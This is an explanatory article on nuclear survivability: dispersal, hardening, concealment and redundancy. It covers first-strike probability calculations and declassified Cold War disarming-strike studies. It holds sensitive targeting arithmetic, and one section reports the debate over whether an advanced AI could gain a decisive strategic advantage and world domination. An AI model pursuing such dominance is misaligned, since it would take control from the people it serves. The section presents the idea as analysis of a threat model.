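# Dispersal, Redundancy and Hardening: Why a Single Blow Rarely Finishes a Complex Society

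## What a single blow would have to destroy

Residual capacity is what a society can still do after an attack, either to retaliate or to recover. Nuclear strategists were arguing about it by the 1950s, when long-range bombers and missiles made it possible to imagine a war that began and ended with one strike. But the question of what would remain of a large modern state after an enemy's best first blow applies to any weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argued in 1959 that deterrence depends on "what we would have left" and not on what we have.

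Governments still plan on that basis. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimate that nine states held about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. Several motives drive the modernization of these arsenals, and in their view perhaps the most important is that each state wants a force that could still retaliate after an enemy struck first.

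### Retaliation and recovery

An attacker who wants a final result must destroy both the enemy's capacity to retaliate and its capacity to recover. The capacity to retaliate matters in the first hours and weeks, and consists of the weapons that survive, the people with authority to order their use, and the links between them. The capacity to recover matters over months and decades, and consists of nearly everything else, including people, food, fuel, factories, power stations and skills. Different attacks target each. A counterforce strike targets military forces, and a disarming strike is a counterforce strike made first, to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. A countervalue strike targets cities, industry and food.

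Either kind can succeed where the other fails. Suppose that a disarming strike on the United States destroyed every missile, submarine and bomber. The cities, the reactors and the weapons engineers would still be there. Kristensen and Korda report that nearly 20,000 plutonium pits, the fissile cores of bombs, are stored at the Pantex Plant in Texas, and these would also survive unless the attacker had hit Pantex too. The country could eventually build new weapons, so the attacker would need to use the interval to dictate terms, occupy the country or go on bombing it. Occupation or further bombing would mean that the war was not a single blow.

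A state whose cities have been destroyed, leaving it no prospect of recovery, can still retaliate if one of its nuclear-armed submarines survives at sea. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. In the same episode, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the British procedure. A submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instruction to fire.

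It is much harder to say how much damage would make recovery impossible. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, written at the RAND Corporation, an American defense research institute, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) disputed the then-fashionable theory that the prospect of some ten million dead would deter the Soviet Union. They replied that the country had lost more than twice that number in the Second World War, along with much of its economy, and had recovered very well. Their own standard was deaths "many times ten million" and an economic setback of at least a generation. This was a judgment about what would frighten Soviet leaders in a bad crisis, not an estimate of the damage a society could not recover from. Even this harsher standard describes a country that eventually recovers.

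### The ability to strike second

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that owning bombs was not enough to provide it. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression folly, even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter assumed that the ten bombers were at ten separate points, in shelters that could survive a blast anywhere outside the bomb crater, and still put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. The odds are so poor partly because Rovere's attacker had a thousand missiles for each bomber, but even in less lopsided cases, the number of weapons before an attack is a poor guide to the number left afterwards. Writing in 1960, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another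 Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter held that a force had to be able to survive a well-coordinated surprise attack.

Surviving the attack is only one of six hurdles Wohlstetter counted for a retaliating force. The force must also run safely and affordably in peacetime, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses there, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters or evacuation. To prevent retaliation, an attacker must stop nearly all the weapons, but it can stop different ones at different hurdles. Lalwani and Winter-Levy reduce the attacker's options to three: destroy the whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry the orders, or build missile defenses good enough to intercept whatever is launched.

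### Dispersal, hardening, concealment and redundancy

Dispersal means spreading assets over many places so that no one strike reaches them all. Until 2025 Russia kept its long-range bombers at two bases, Engels and Ukrainka. That year Ukrainian drones damaged several of the aircraft, and Kristensen and Korda saw in satellite images that Russia had spread significant numbers of them over three other airfields. More bases force an attacker to mount a larger raid, which is easier to detect and harder to coordinate. Wohlstetter nonetheless doubted that dispersal could be the main form of protection. An attacker can answer each new base by buying one more weapon, while the defender has to pay for the whole base. Each base also still holds a great deal of value, since a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years.

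Hardening means building or burying an asset so that it survives a nearby strike. Some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, which Lalwani says is deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Missile silos sit much closer to the surface, and their safety depends on how often the attacker misses. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about 90 percent by the time they wrote. The chance rose because the missiles had become more accurate.

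Concealment means keeping the attacker from knowing where an asset is, by hiding it or moving it. A missile truck can be hidden under a bridge, but movement conceals as well as netting does, because a truck that has driven for an hour since the last satellite pass could be anywhere within a wide circle. This protection can be lost all at once. A silo is still hard to destroy after the enemy has mapped it, but a truck has little protection once its position is known. Wohlstetter and Rowen raised a related problem with any moving platform that fires its missiles one after another, since the first launch may reveal its position before it has fired the rest.

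Redundancy means having several assets or routes that can each do the same job. If an order to fire can travel by buried cable, by radio or through an aircraft, the enemy has to cut all three. People often confuse redundancy with dispersal, and the two tend to occur together, but a system can have one without the other. Ten plants in ten towns that each make a different part of the same engine are dispersed but not redundant, because losing any one of them stops production. Two identical generators in one basement are redundant, but a single flood can disable both. The flood is an example of a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly independent assets at once. Faulty software can likewise disable three radio networks that all run it, even if they are miles apart.

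### Where the capacity lies

The four main kinds of launcher are each protected differently. Silos are fixed and visible to satellites, so they rely on hardening, numbers and speed. The United States has 400 long-range missiles in silos, each with a single warhead, and an attacker must assign at least one accurate warhead to each silo. Those warheads must also arrive before the missiles launch, or they will hit empty silos. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian missiles in silos and on submarines are ready to launch within minutes.

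Bombers on the ground are the easiest of the four to destroy. Taking off or scattering to other airfields makes them safer, but both require warning. Wohlstetter calculated from congressional hearings that only about 4 percent of American bombers were in the air at any given time in the 1950s, some without bombs or full fuel tanks, though many Americans believed that a third were always airborne and ready for combat. Russian bombers today do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and crews would need hours or days to load them.

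Ballistic-missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles, depend almost entirely on concealment for protection. So do mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire a missile and then move. A submarine in port or a launcher in its garage has lost most of that protection, so the number at sea or in the field matters more than the total number.

These weapons are of little use without someone to order their launch. Decapitation is an attack on leaders, or on their means of giving orders, meant to paralyze the rest. The target can look very small. Kristensen and colleagues note that only three people, the Russian president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff, seem to hold the briefcases that can authorize a Russian nuclear launch, and that the president's order needs the signature of one of the other two. States protect against decapitation with buried and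 airborne command posts, lawful successors, and arrangements that need no living leader, such as the British letter and the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Winter-Levy, Perimeter was meant to trigger retaliation automatically once the national command was gone.

A society's capacity to recover lies in its industry, power grids and people, most of which nobody arranged to survive a war. No one can hide a city, and few factories stand behind reinforced concrete. Any protection they have comes from being numerous and spread out, and it can be considerable. Wohlstetter and Rowen put the population of the 135 largest Soviet cities at about forty million, roughly a fifth of the country. An attack that killed everyone in these cities would have left the other four fifths alive, though without most of the places that ran their railways, ministries and hospitals. Power grids are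 less certain to be protected this way, because a network that covers a continent may still depend on a few large substations.

### The nuclear triad

A state has a nuclear triad when it can deliver nuclear weapons from land-based missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Atlantic Council's *In defense of the US maintaining a balanced nuclear triad* calls the three legs mutually supporting. They provide redundancy because each has different weaknesses. A sensor that exposed submarines would not make silos easier to destroy, and a more accurate warhead would be no use against a submarine that no one can find. Few states have all three legs in large numbers. Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 show how much the mixes differ.

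| State | Warheads in the military stockpile | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 | 13 | 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 400 | 14 | 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | 775 | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | none | 4 | 50 fighters |
| Britain | 225 | none | 4 | none |

(The Russian and American launchers and aircraft are the long-range ones only. China's 775 include 300 launchers of intermediate range, of which about a third have a nuclear role.)

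Britain relies entirely on concealment to protect its nuclear force. One of its four missile submarines is always on patrol with about 40 warheads, and it is the part of the force that would be hardest to reach in a surprise attack. The force consists of few targets and has little redundancy, and delays in refitting the other submarines have stretched patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to a reported 150 to 200. The government plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission, but their nuclear bombs would stay in American custody.

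Russia and China also send missiles out on roads, for reasons of geography and politics. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean, and the US Navy was for a time fairly good at following them. American submarines sail straight into the Atlantic and Pacific. Winter-Levy thinks American voters would not put up with nuclear missiles being driven past their houses, and Wohlstetter expected similar trouble in 1958 over proposals to put truck convoys on European roads. China's posture is changing fastest. The country has long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which guards against accidents but slows any reply. It is now filling new silo fields and building an early-warning system that would let it launch before an attack arrived.

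### Decisive strategic advantage

These defenses also come up in debates about advanced AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Some writers think that a machine much better than people at invention could provide such a lead by producing one decisive technology. Others answer that hidden submarines, deep bunkers and scattered launchers would be an obstacle. The blogger pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the two positions cannot both be right about the same technology, because mutual deterrence assumes that the victim of a first strike can always hit back unbearably hard, while a decisive advantage assumes that it cannot.

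The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that such an advantage is relative to its time, since technology that could dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. pimpale takes the term to mean that the holder must be able to stop every rival from developing stronger technology and must plausibly be willing to do so. The United States came closest early in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union still lacked a practical means of delivering atomic weapons. Several senior officers wanted a preventive war, but the idea got no further than a strategy exercise.

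No attacker has ever removed both capacities from a large modern state in one blow, so the evidence is indirect. It includes probability calculations and declassified staff studies of disarming strikes, engineering work on finding submarines and trucks, the record of wartime hunts for hidden missiles and of recent strikes on Iran, and tests of emergency government. The evidence on recovery comes from bombing surveys, economic studies, network theory, the history of occupied countries and the biology of epidemics. For weapons that do not yet exist, there are only scenarios.

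## Calculating the chance that nothing survives

Suppose an attacker strikes n targets and has the same probability p of destroying each, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance of destroying all of them is p^n, and the average number of survivors is n(1 − p). If p is 0.99, an attack on 100 targets leaves one survivor on average and has a 37 percent chance of leaving none. An attack on 400 targets, the number of American missiles in silos, leaves four survivors on average and has a less than 2 percent chance of leaving none.

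| Chance of destroying each target | Average survivors out of 400 | Clean sweep of 20 | Clean sweep of 100 | Clean sweep of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 12% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 99% | 4 | 82% | 37% | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

For a 90 percent chance of destroying all 400, the attacker needs p to be about 0.9997, which allows one failure in roughly 3,800 attempts. If a few surviving weapons would not deter the attacker, it could accept a less strict standard.

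Small arsenals are in much more danger. Glaser and Fetter (2016) considered an American first strike on the roughly 20 silos that then held China's older long-range missiles. They put the chance that no missile would survive at 55 to 95 percent, provided American intelligence had found every silo. With the same odds per silo, the chance that no missile would survive in 400 silos is between one in 150,000 and 36 percent.

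The formula also covers missile defense, where the chance of stopping every warhead is the chance of stopping one, raised to the power of the number of warheads. In *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, Wilkening (1999) calculated that the specification for the planned American national system amounted to a 67 percent chance that none of 20 warheads would get through. A defense that would be useless against a full attack may still matter a great deal against the few missiles that survive a first strike. If the strike destroys each of 400 single-warhead missiles with probability 0.99, and the defense stops four fifths of what the survivors launch, the chance that nothing lands rises from under 2 percent to 45 percent.

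### One silo, one warhead

For a hardened target such as a silo, p depends mainly on two distances. The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius of the circle within which half the shots land. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, gives the standard formula for a single shot:

chance of a kill = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

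If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is 50 percent, as the definition of CEP requires. If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and the chance is 94 percent. A second, independent warhead raises it to 99.6 percent. Across 400 silos, that still leaves about 1.6 survivors on average and only a 21 percent chance that none survive.

A third warhead for each silo would raise the chance of destroying every silo to 91 percent, if every warhead worked. If one in ten failed, the chance would be only 22 percent with three warheads per silo and 79 percent with four. Four per silo would take 1,600 warheads, more than the 1,428 Russia had declared on its ballistic missiles when Evans and Schwalbe of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory analyzed the problem in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Their Role in Future Nuclear Forces* (2017).

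Accuracy matters far more than explosive power. In Evans and Schwalbe's approximation, the lethal radius is proportional to the cube root of the warhead's yield divided by the silo's hardness, the blast pressure it can withstand. Halving the typical miss distance (CEP) therefore helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) tabulates how much "lethality", a measure that combines yield and accuracy, an attacker needs against a silo built to withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch. A 90 percent chance of destroying the silo takes 71 units, 99 percent takes 143, and 99.9 percent takes 213, so each additional nine takes about 71 more units. To keep the same chance of destroying every silo in a force ten times larger, an attacker needs roughly one more nine per silo. Destroying all of a large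 force is therefore demanding but possible.

### Barraging a mobile launcher

If a mobile launcher leaves its garrison at 60 kilometers an hour and the warheads arrive 30 minutes later, the launcher could be anywhere within a circle 30 kilometers in radius, an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. A weapon with a lethal radius of 3 kilometers covers about 28 square kilometers. Covering the whole circle would therefore take roughly 100 weapons, ignoring overlap.

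Evans and Schwalbe calculate that overlap raises the number of weapons needed by about a fifth, even when they land in a perfect honeycomb pattern. If the 100 weapons fell at random, they would leave about 37 percent of the circle untouched, by a rule that Washburn illustrates with scattered confetti. A lethal radius of 3 kilometers is also generous against a vehicle designed to withstand blast. For such launchers, Evans and Schwalbe use radii of 0.74 to 1.58 kilometers with warheads of 100 to 500 kilotons. At those radii, covering the same circle takes about 430 to 2,000 weapons.

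Destroying launchers that have dispersed before the attack takes even more warheads. The three American missile bases have about 64,000 square kilometers of usable land between them, and Evans and Schwalbe found that it would take 10,000 to 45,000 warheads to barrage all of it. Fewer warheads are needed when the deployment area is smaller. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Case for Mobile ICBMs*, Congressman Les Aspin's staff estimated that 112 Soviet SS-18 missiles could destroy 90 percent of 500 small mobile missiles spread over 4,000 square miles. With ten warheads on each SS-18, that is about 1,100 warheads for an area a sixth as large.

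Roads help the attacker by narrowing the launcher's possible locations from an area to a few lines. If only four roads lead out of the garrison, the launcher must be somewhere along 120 kilometers of pavement, and about 20 weapons with a 3-kilometer lethal radius would cover it. Fresh tracking data help even more, since the area where the launcher could be grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. A position ten minutes old requires 11 weapons instead of 100. But that time includes the missile's flight, so a missile that takes half an hour to arrive loses most of this benefit unless its target stays put or keeps to a predictable route. Glaser and Fetter estimated that a few to a dozen warheads would probably destroy a Chinese launcher spotted moving down a highway. China then had 25 DF-31A mobile missiles. If the United States could reliably detect them all, it would need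 as few as 25 weapons if they were parked, and 100 to 300 if they were moving along roads.

### Failures that many targets share

The calculations so far assume that each target survives or is destroyed independently of the others. But the weapons in a real force depend on some of the same things, and a common-cause failure can disable them all, however many there are. Suppose that in 95 wars out of 100 an attack destroys each of 400 launchers independently with probability 0.99. In the other five, the attacker has also broken a code on which every launch order depends, and no launcher can fire. The chance that nobody can retaliate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.018, or 6.7 percent. Building 1,000 launchers instead of 400 reduces it to 5 percent, and adding more would not reduce it further. A radio signal that every launcher needs, a faulty part from a single supplier or a harbor that shelters the whole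 fleet could have the same effect.

The weakness is easy to overlook because the broken code raises the chance of losing any one launcher only from 99 percent to 99.05 percent. Adding launchers of the same type does not fix it, but a second force with its own codes, suppliers and bases would help. If each force has a 5 percent chance of a fatal flaw shared by all its launchers, and the two forces' flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail this way is one in 400.

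Attackers have common-cause failures too. Wilkening shows that extra interceptors cannot overcome a fault that affects every shot, such as a radar that mistakes a warhead for a decoy. Similarly, extra warheads cannot make up for wrong coordinates. If an attacker has bad coordinates for one silo in a hundred, firing more warheads at those coordinates will not bring the average p above 0.99. If there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker's intelligence has missed a regiment of launchers, the chance of destroying every launcher cannot exceed 90 percent, even with perfect weapons.

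Missile guidance has the same problem on a smaller scale. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) examined a Soviet strike on the 1,000 American Minuteman silos. Random errors in 2,000 warheads would largely average out. But a misjudged wind over a missile field, or an error in the map of the earth's gravity, would push many warheads off in the same direction. For such an error, the whole attack is "only a single trial". An offset of about 280 meters would reduce the share of silos destroyed from 72 percent to 50 percent.

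Correlation between failures can also help the attacker. Suppose an attacker's intelligence is perfect 99 times in 100, in which case the strike destroys all 400 targets, and worthless once in 100, in which case all 400 survive. Each target still has a 99 percent chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still four, but the chance of destroying every target is now 99 percent instead of under 2 percent. For any given average p, shared failures of this sort make both complete success and disastrous failure more likely. The attacker's chances can therefore exceed the low figures in the table, which hold only so far as the failures are independent.

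### Arriving at the same moment

The formulas also assume that the missiles under attack stay in their silos. Two warheads cannot reach the same silo at the same time, because radiation from the first explosion would destroy the second warhead, an effect called fratricide. If the second arrives a little later, it has to fly through debris. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that particles big enough to destroy it would take up to 20 minutes to fall back to the ground. A missile leaving its silo moves much more slowly than an incoming warhead, so it could pass through the same cloud safely. Any missile that survived the first wave might therefore be launched before the second wave arrived. The attacker could try to prevent this by exploding more warheads over the silo fields at regular intervals, a tactic called pindown, but that takes still more weapons.

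An attacker must also coordinate strikes on different kinds of targets. In 1983 some American bombers stood ready to take off within 15 minutes, so only missiles from nearby submarines could catch them on the ground. Soviet submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, and the land-based missiles that could needed about half an hour to arrive. Explosions at the bomber bases would have given the silo crews more than 15 minutes' warning. Bunn and Tsipis expected accurate submarine missiles to weaken this protection, and the improvement in American warheads that Lieber and Press measured suggests they were right.

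A state that detects an attack can also launch under attack, firing its missiles before the incoming warheads land. For the attacker this is a common-cause failure, because one decision can empty every silo. If there is a 20 percent chance that the victim will launch in time, the chance of catching every missile on the ground cannot exceed 80 percent, however accurate the attacker's weapons are. Bunn and Tsipis noted that the United States had renounced the policy for fear of a catastrophic error, but they doubted that a Soviet planner could rely on that renunciation.

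Launching under attack requires sensors that give warning and a command system that can act on it within minutes. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit. It concludes that the new silos add little to China's ability to retaliate unless China builds a stronger warning system and adopts a mature launch-under-attack posture.

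### Where the value of p comes from

Bunn and Tsipis show that an attacker can put little trust in a single estimate of p, because it falls quickly under less favorable assumptions. They began with a Soviet warhead with a lethal radius of about 300 meters and a CEP of 250 meters, which gives a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo with one shot and 86 percent with two. Assuming that only three quarters of the missiles worked lowered the two-shot figure to 72 percent. Mild fratricide lowered it to 65 percent, and modestly unfavorable accuracy, reliability, yield and silo hardness together lowered it to 45 percent. Across these estimates, the number of Minuteman missiles left in their silos rose from 140 to 550, so none came close to destroying the whole force.

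Improved accuracy removes some of this doubt. Bunn and Tsipis found that halving the CEP would let the same attack destroy more than 80 percent of the silos even with some fratricide and bad luck, because a warhead twice as accurate as it needs to be can tolerate an error of 10 or 20 percent.

Flight testing removes only some of this doubt. A new American missile in that period had 25 to 30 flight tests, then five to ten a year. Thirty straight successes would still be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10 percent. To establish a p of 0.9997 with 95 percent confidence, an attacker would need more than 11,000 successes in a row. Launching missiles one at a time also cannot reveal failures that occur only when hundreds fly at once.

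No one can rehearse a first strike on the real target. American test warheads came down over a Pacific lagoon with some of the calmest air in the world. The Soviet Union flew most of its tests over about 6,500 kilometers, although many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. When Bunn and Tsipis wrote, nobody had exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion or tested fratricide. A real attack would also depend on several hundred people doing their jobs on time, under conditions none of them had experienced.

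Wilkening reports that the Patriot interceptor's chance of destroying its target in the 1991 Gulf War was apparently between 9 and 25 percent, and possibly lower, far below its designers' estimates. The Iraqi missiles were so badly built that they broke up and swerved in flight, which nobody had planned for.

One response is to treat p itself as uncertain. *Probability distributions for weapon system effectiveness*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, does this by giving a range of values to both the weapon's lethal radius and its CEP. This can greatly change the estimated chance of destroying every target. If a planner thinks p is equally likely to be 0.98 or 1, the chance of destroying all 400 targets is about 50 percent, whereas using the average of 0.99 would give about 2 percent.

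Calculations can show how uncertain inputs affect the result, but they cannot determine which input values are right. Evans and Schwalbe estimated that an attack on launchers fleeing their garrisons in every direction would require anywhere from 120 warheads, which Russia could easily spare, to more than 10,000, which exceeded its supply. They concluded that no reliable estimate was possible without better values for the number of garrisons, the speed and hardness of the vehicles, and the time launchers need to leave the garage after an alarm.

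## Cold War staff studies and later models of a disarming strike

Governments know more than outside analysts about alert times, weapon reliability and the location of enemy bases. During the Cold War, American officials and their advisers used that knowledge to work out disarming strikes in detail, from takeoff to casualties. The United States has since declassified parts of several of these studies. Some describe a Soviet attack that planners feared, and others describe an American attack they considered.

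### RAND's attacks on American bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how well its bombers would survive an atomic attack. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared possible bases by their distance from targets, supplies and Soviet attackers' starting points. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the flight for both American bombers and Soviet attackers. Wohlstetter later estimated that Soviet forces could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on nearby bases as at intercontinental range. Early in the 1950s the Air Force decided to bring many bombers home and keep the overseas bases mainly for refueling.

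RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) concluded that the bombers at home were also in serious danger. In one hypothetical attack set in 1956, the Soviet Union sends 148 bombers at night, at about 1,000 feet, along routes that avoid most of the radars. Three to eight of them head for each target, and 102 bombs explode. The bases get about 30 minutes' warning on average, but most American crews need many hours to prepare their aircraft for combat. The attack destroys 95 percent of the aircraft and uses only a fifth of the Soviet long-range force. It needs so few bombers because the American force and its bomb stockpiles are at just 35 points in the United States.

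RAND also considered a case in which the defenders had four hours' warning before the first bomb fell. Most of the American aircraft escaped, but at most 12 percent were ready to fight. A second wave of 100 bombers then struck the airfields where the others would have landed.

The government's own war games had been more reassuring, because the Soviet attack devastated the United States but never prevented a devastating reply. RAND objected that the players had assumed a fixed amount of warning, when a sensible attacker would do everything possible to reduce it. Wohlstetter called enemy plans that suited the defender "Western-preferred Soviet strategies". The columnist Joseph Alsop had argued that a surprise attack was hopeless because the Soviet Union would have to hit 400 American bomber bases in NATO countries alone, but Wohlstetter pointed out that there were fewer than 40.

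RAND proposed some fifty remedies, including better radar coverage to the south, faster takeoffs and shelters for aircraft, which would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense. The case for urgency, however, rested on forecasts of Soviet strength. The analysts modeled raids in 1961 by 300 or 500 long-range bombers and by 250 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and they considered their estimates of Soviet capabilities reasonable or low. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), the White House adviser Carl Kaysen used figures of 70 Soviet heavy bombers and at most eight ICBM sites while considering how the United States might destroy them first.

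### The war plan of 1961 and Kaysen's alternative

Kaysen, a Harvard economist, wrote his memo on September 5, 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to Berlin. He thought the existing war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan or SIOP-62, was wrong for the crisis. On an hour's warning, nearly 900 aircraft and missiles would carry almost 1,500 nuclear weapons. With 28 hours to prepare, about 2,300 would carry some 3,400 weapons to 1,077 aim points, which covered bases and cities together throughout the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The smaller attack was expected to kill 37 percent of the Soviet population and the full one 54 percent, counting only deaths in the first 72 hours. The plan's 16 options differed only in how many weapons were ready.

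Despite its destructiveness, SIOP-62 was a poor disarming strike. The bombers would arrive in mass and blast corridors through the air defenses, almost certainly giving the Soviet Union time to launch some weapons. Officials estimated 16 million or more American casualties.

Kaysen proposed a much smaller surprise raid. His list had 88 aim points: 46 home bases of Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases from which they could reach the United States, and two points at each of eight ICBM sites. Attacks on the staging bases could wait an hour. Of the other 62 points, 21 lay close enough to a neighbor for one aircraft to bomb both, so 41 bombers could cover them all. To allow for losses on the way, 55 would enter Soviet airspace. They would cross the radar line at low altitude in many separate places and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes of each other. Kaysen thought the raid might kill between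 half a million and a million Soviet citizens. The United States would hold back most of its force and threaten to destroy Soviet cities if the Soviets fired their surviving weapons.

For the plan to work, every target had to be soft enough for the bombs to destroy, and Soviet defenses had to shoot down none of the attacking planes. The allowance for losses was, in Kaysen's words, "quite arbitrary". Medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which made up another 25 or so aim points, would have to be hit in later strikes or held back by threats. A submarine on patrol, a bomber already in the air or an undiscovered missile site would escape even a perfect raid.

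The war planners themselves expected the average aim point in SIOP-62 to have an 87 percent chance of being hit by at least one weapon that exploded. At that rate, a single pass over 88 points would miss about 11 of them, and the chance of hitting all 88 would be roughly one in 200,000. A second, independent pass would reduce the misses to one or two, if the Soviet weapons were still there.

Kaysen accepted that some Soviet weapons might survive a disarming strike. He estimated the whole Soviet long-range force at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons, and thought that anywhere from none to nearly all of its weapons might still reach American targets. A few megatons would be enough to kill 5 to 13 million Americans, since a handful of large weapons could practically wipe out New York and Chicago.

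Washington also did not know how many missiles it had to find. Kaysen's target list allowed for at most eight ICBM sites, but his table of possible Soviet retaliation listed 52 missiles. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, reports that the latest intelligence that September put the number of launch pads at about 20, and that General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command, did not believe it. According to The American Prospect, an estimate later in the year showed only four ICBMs in place, all on low alert at a test site. Fewer missiles would have made the raid easier, but a president choosing among estimates of four, 20 and 52 could not have known beforehand whether the target list was complete.

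The success of Kaysen's raid depended on speed as much as on numbers. On September 20 President Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviet missiles could be launched. Burr quotes a report from a week later that gave the time as up to three hours from routine standby, but only five to ten minutes if the crews were on alert and the missiles fueled. The raid could therefore catch a force in its normal peacetime state, but perhaps not one that expected trouble. But Kaysen intended it for use after American troops had suffered a serious defeat in Europe, and in his draft instructions he told planners to assume that both sides were already on high alert.

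General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended SIOP-62 as better than any earlier plan. He conceded the need for more flexibility but argued that too few American weapons could survive an attack to allow much of it. According to Burr, this tacit rejection left Kennedy with no military alternative to the plan's massive attack.

### Striking first and striking second in October 1961

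*Consequences of Thermonuclear War Under Various Conditions of Outbreak*, a draft memorandum to Kennedy dated October 28, 1961, compares four ways a war might start in the following months. In the first, ten B-52 bombers fly through gaps in Soviet radar coverage at 500 feet, drop their bombs just after the first American missiles land, and clear the way for a larger follow-up attack. The other three cases differ in who attacks and whether the victim is ready.

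| First strike | State of the victim | Main weapons that survive or escape | Deaths if they are used against cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Soviet forces not on alert | At most 2 ICBMs, 5 submarine missiles, 48 heavy and medium bombers, 30 medium-range missiles | Up to 9 million Americans and 35 million Western Europeans |
| American | Soviet forces on alert | 2 ICBMs, 45 submarine missiles, 165 heavy and medium bombers, 80 medium-range missiles | 47 million Americans and 64 million Western Europeans |
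| Soviet | American forces surprised | 5 ICBMs, 64 submarine missiles, 45 bombers, 320 shorter-range aircraft and missiles | About 90 million Russians |
| Soviet | American alert bombers take off | About 735 bombers | 185 million Russians |

Putting the Soviet forces on alert multiplies American deaths by five, although the attacker's weapons hardly change. Part of the increase comes from an assumption, which the draft calls very pessimistic, that the Soviet Union would fire on radar warning without waiting for the first explosion. The lower figure of 9 million could also be too high, because bad targeting might halve it and evacuating the cities might halve it again.

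The third case is the best available estimate of what a well-executed Soviet surprise attack would have left of the American force. The attack puts 100 bombs on Strategic Air Command's bases in the United States and 200 on American forces overseas. Kaysen's inventory of SIOP-62 gives a rough idea of the losses. It lists about 1,200 B-52 and B-47 bombers, so the 45 survivors are less than 4 percent, about the same share as in RAND's 1956 attack despite five years of improvements. Five of 79 ICBMs remain, but 64 of the 80 Polaris missiles, which were hidden on submarines, are still usable.

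*Consequences of Thermonuclear War Under Various Conditions of Outbreak* rates the Soviet Union as only marginally able to mount such an attack and considers the fourth case far more likely. It also warns that war-game calculations are only approximate. The differences between the cases are more believable than any single death toll, because all four use the same assumptions about population and weapons.

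### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee

In 1955, President Eisenhower's government set up the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret staff under the National Security Council, to estimate what a nuclear war would do to both sides. Its annual reports each described a hypothetical war a few years in the future. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014) traces the subcommittee's conclusions from 1957 to 1963.

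The 1957 report described a Soviet attack in 1960 that killed between 46 and 85 million Americans, depending mostly on the readiness of the air defenses. The American reply left the Soviet Union unable to launch another nuclear attack on the United States. That reply depended on the warning given by smuggled bombs, which exploded in New York and Washington at the start of the war and gave the American bombers time to take off. RAND had complained about this habit of giving the defender warning.

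In the 1958 report's hypothetical war, 553 Soviet weapons killed 50 million of 179 million Americans, and the American retaliation killed 196 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies within a month. The subcommittee nevertheless found that the "balance of strength" would favor the United States. In the 1959 report, the Soviet Union also suffered the greater damage. Kaysen described the reasoning behind this narrow optimism as the idea that if the United States lost 30 percent of its people and the enemy lost 60 percent, the United States had somehow won.

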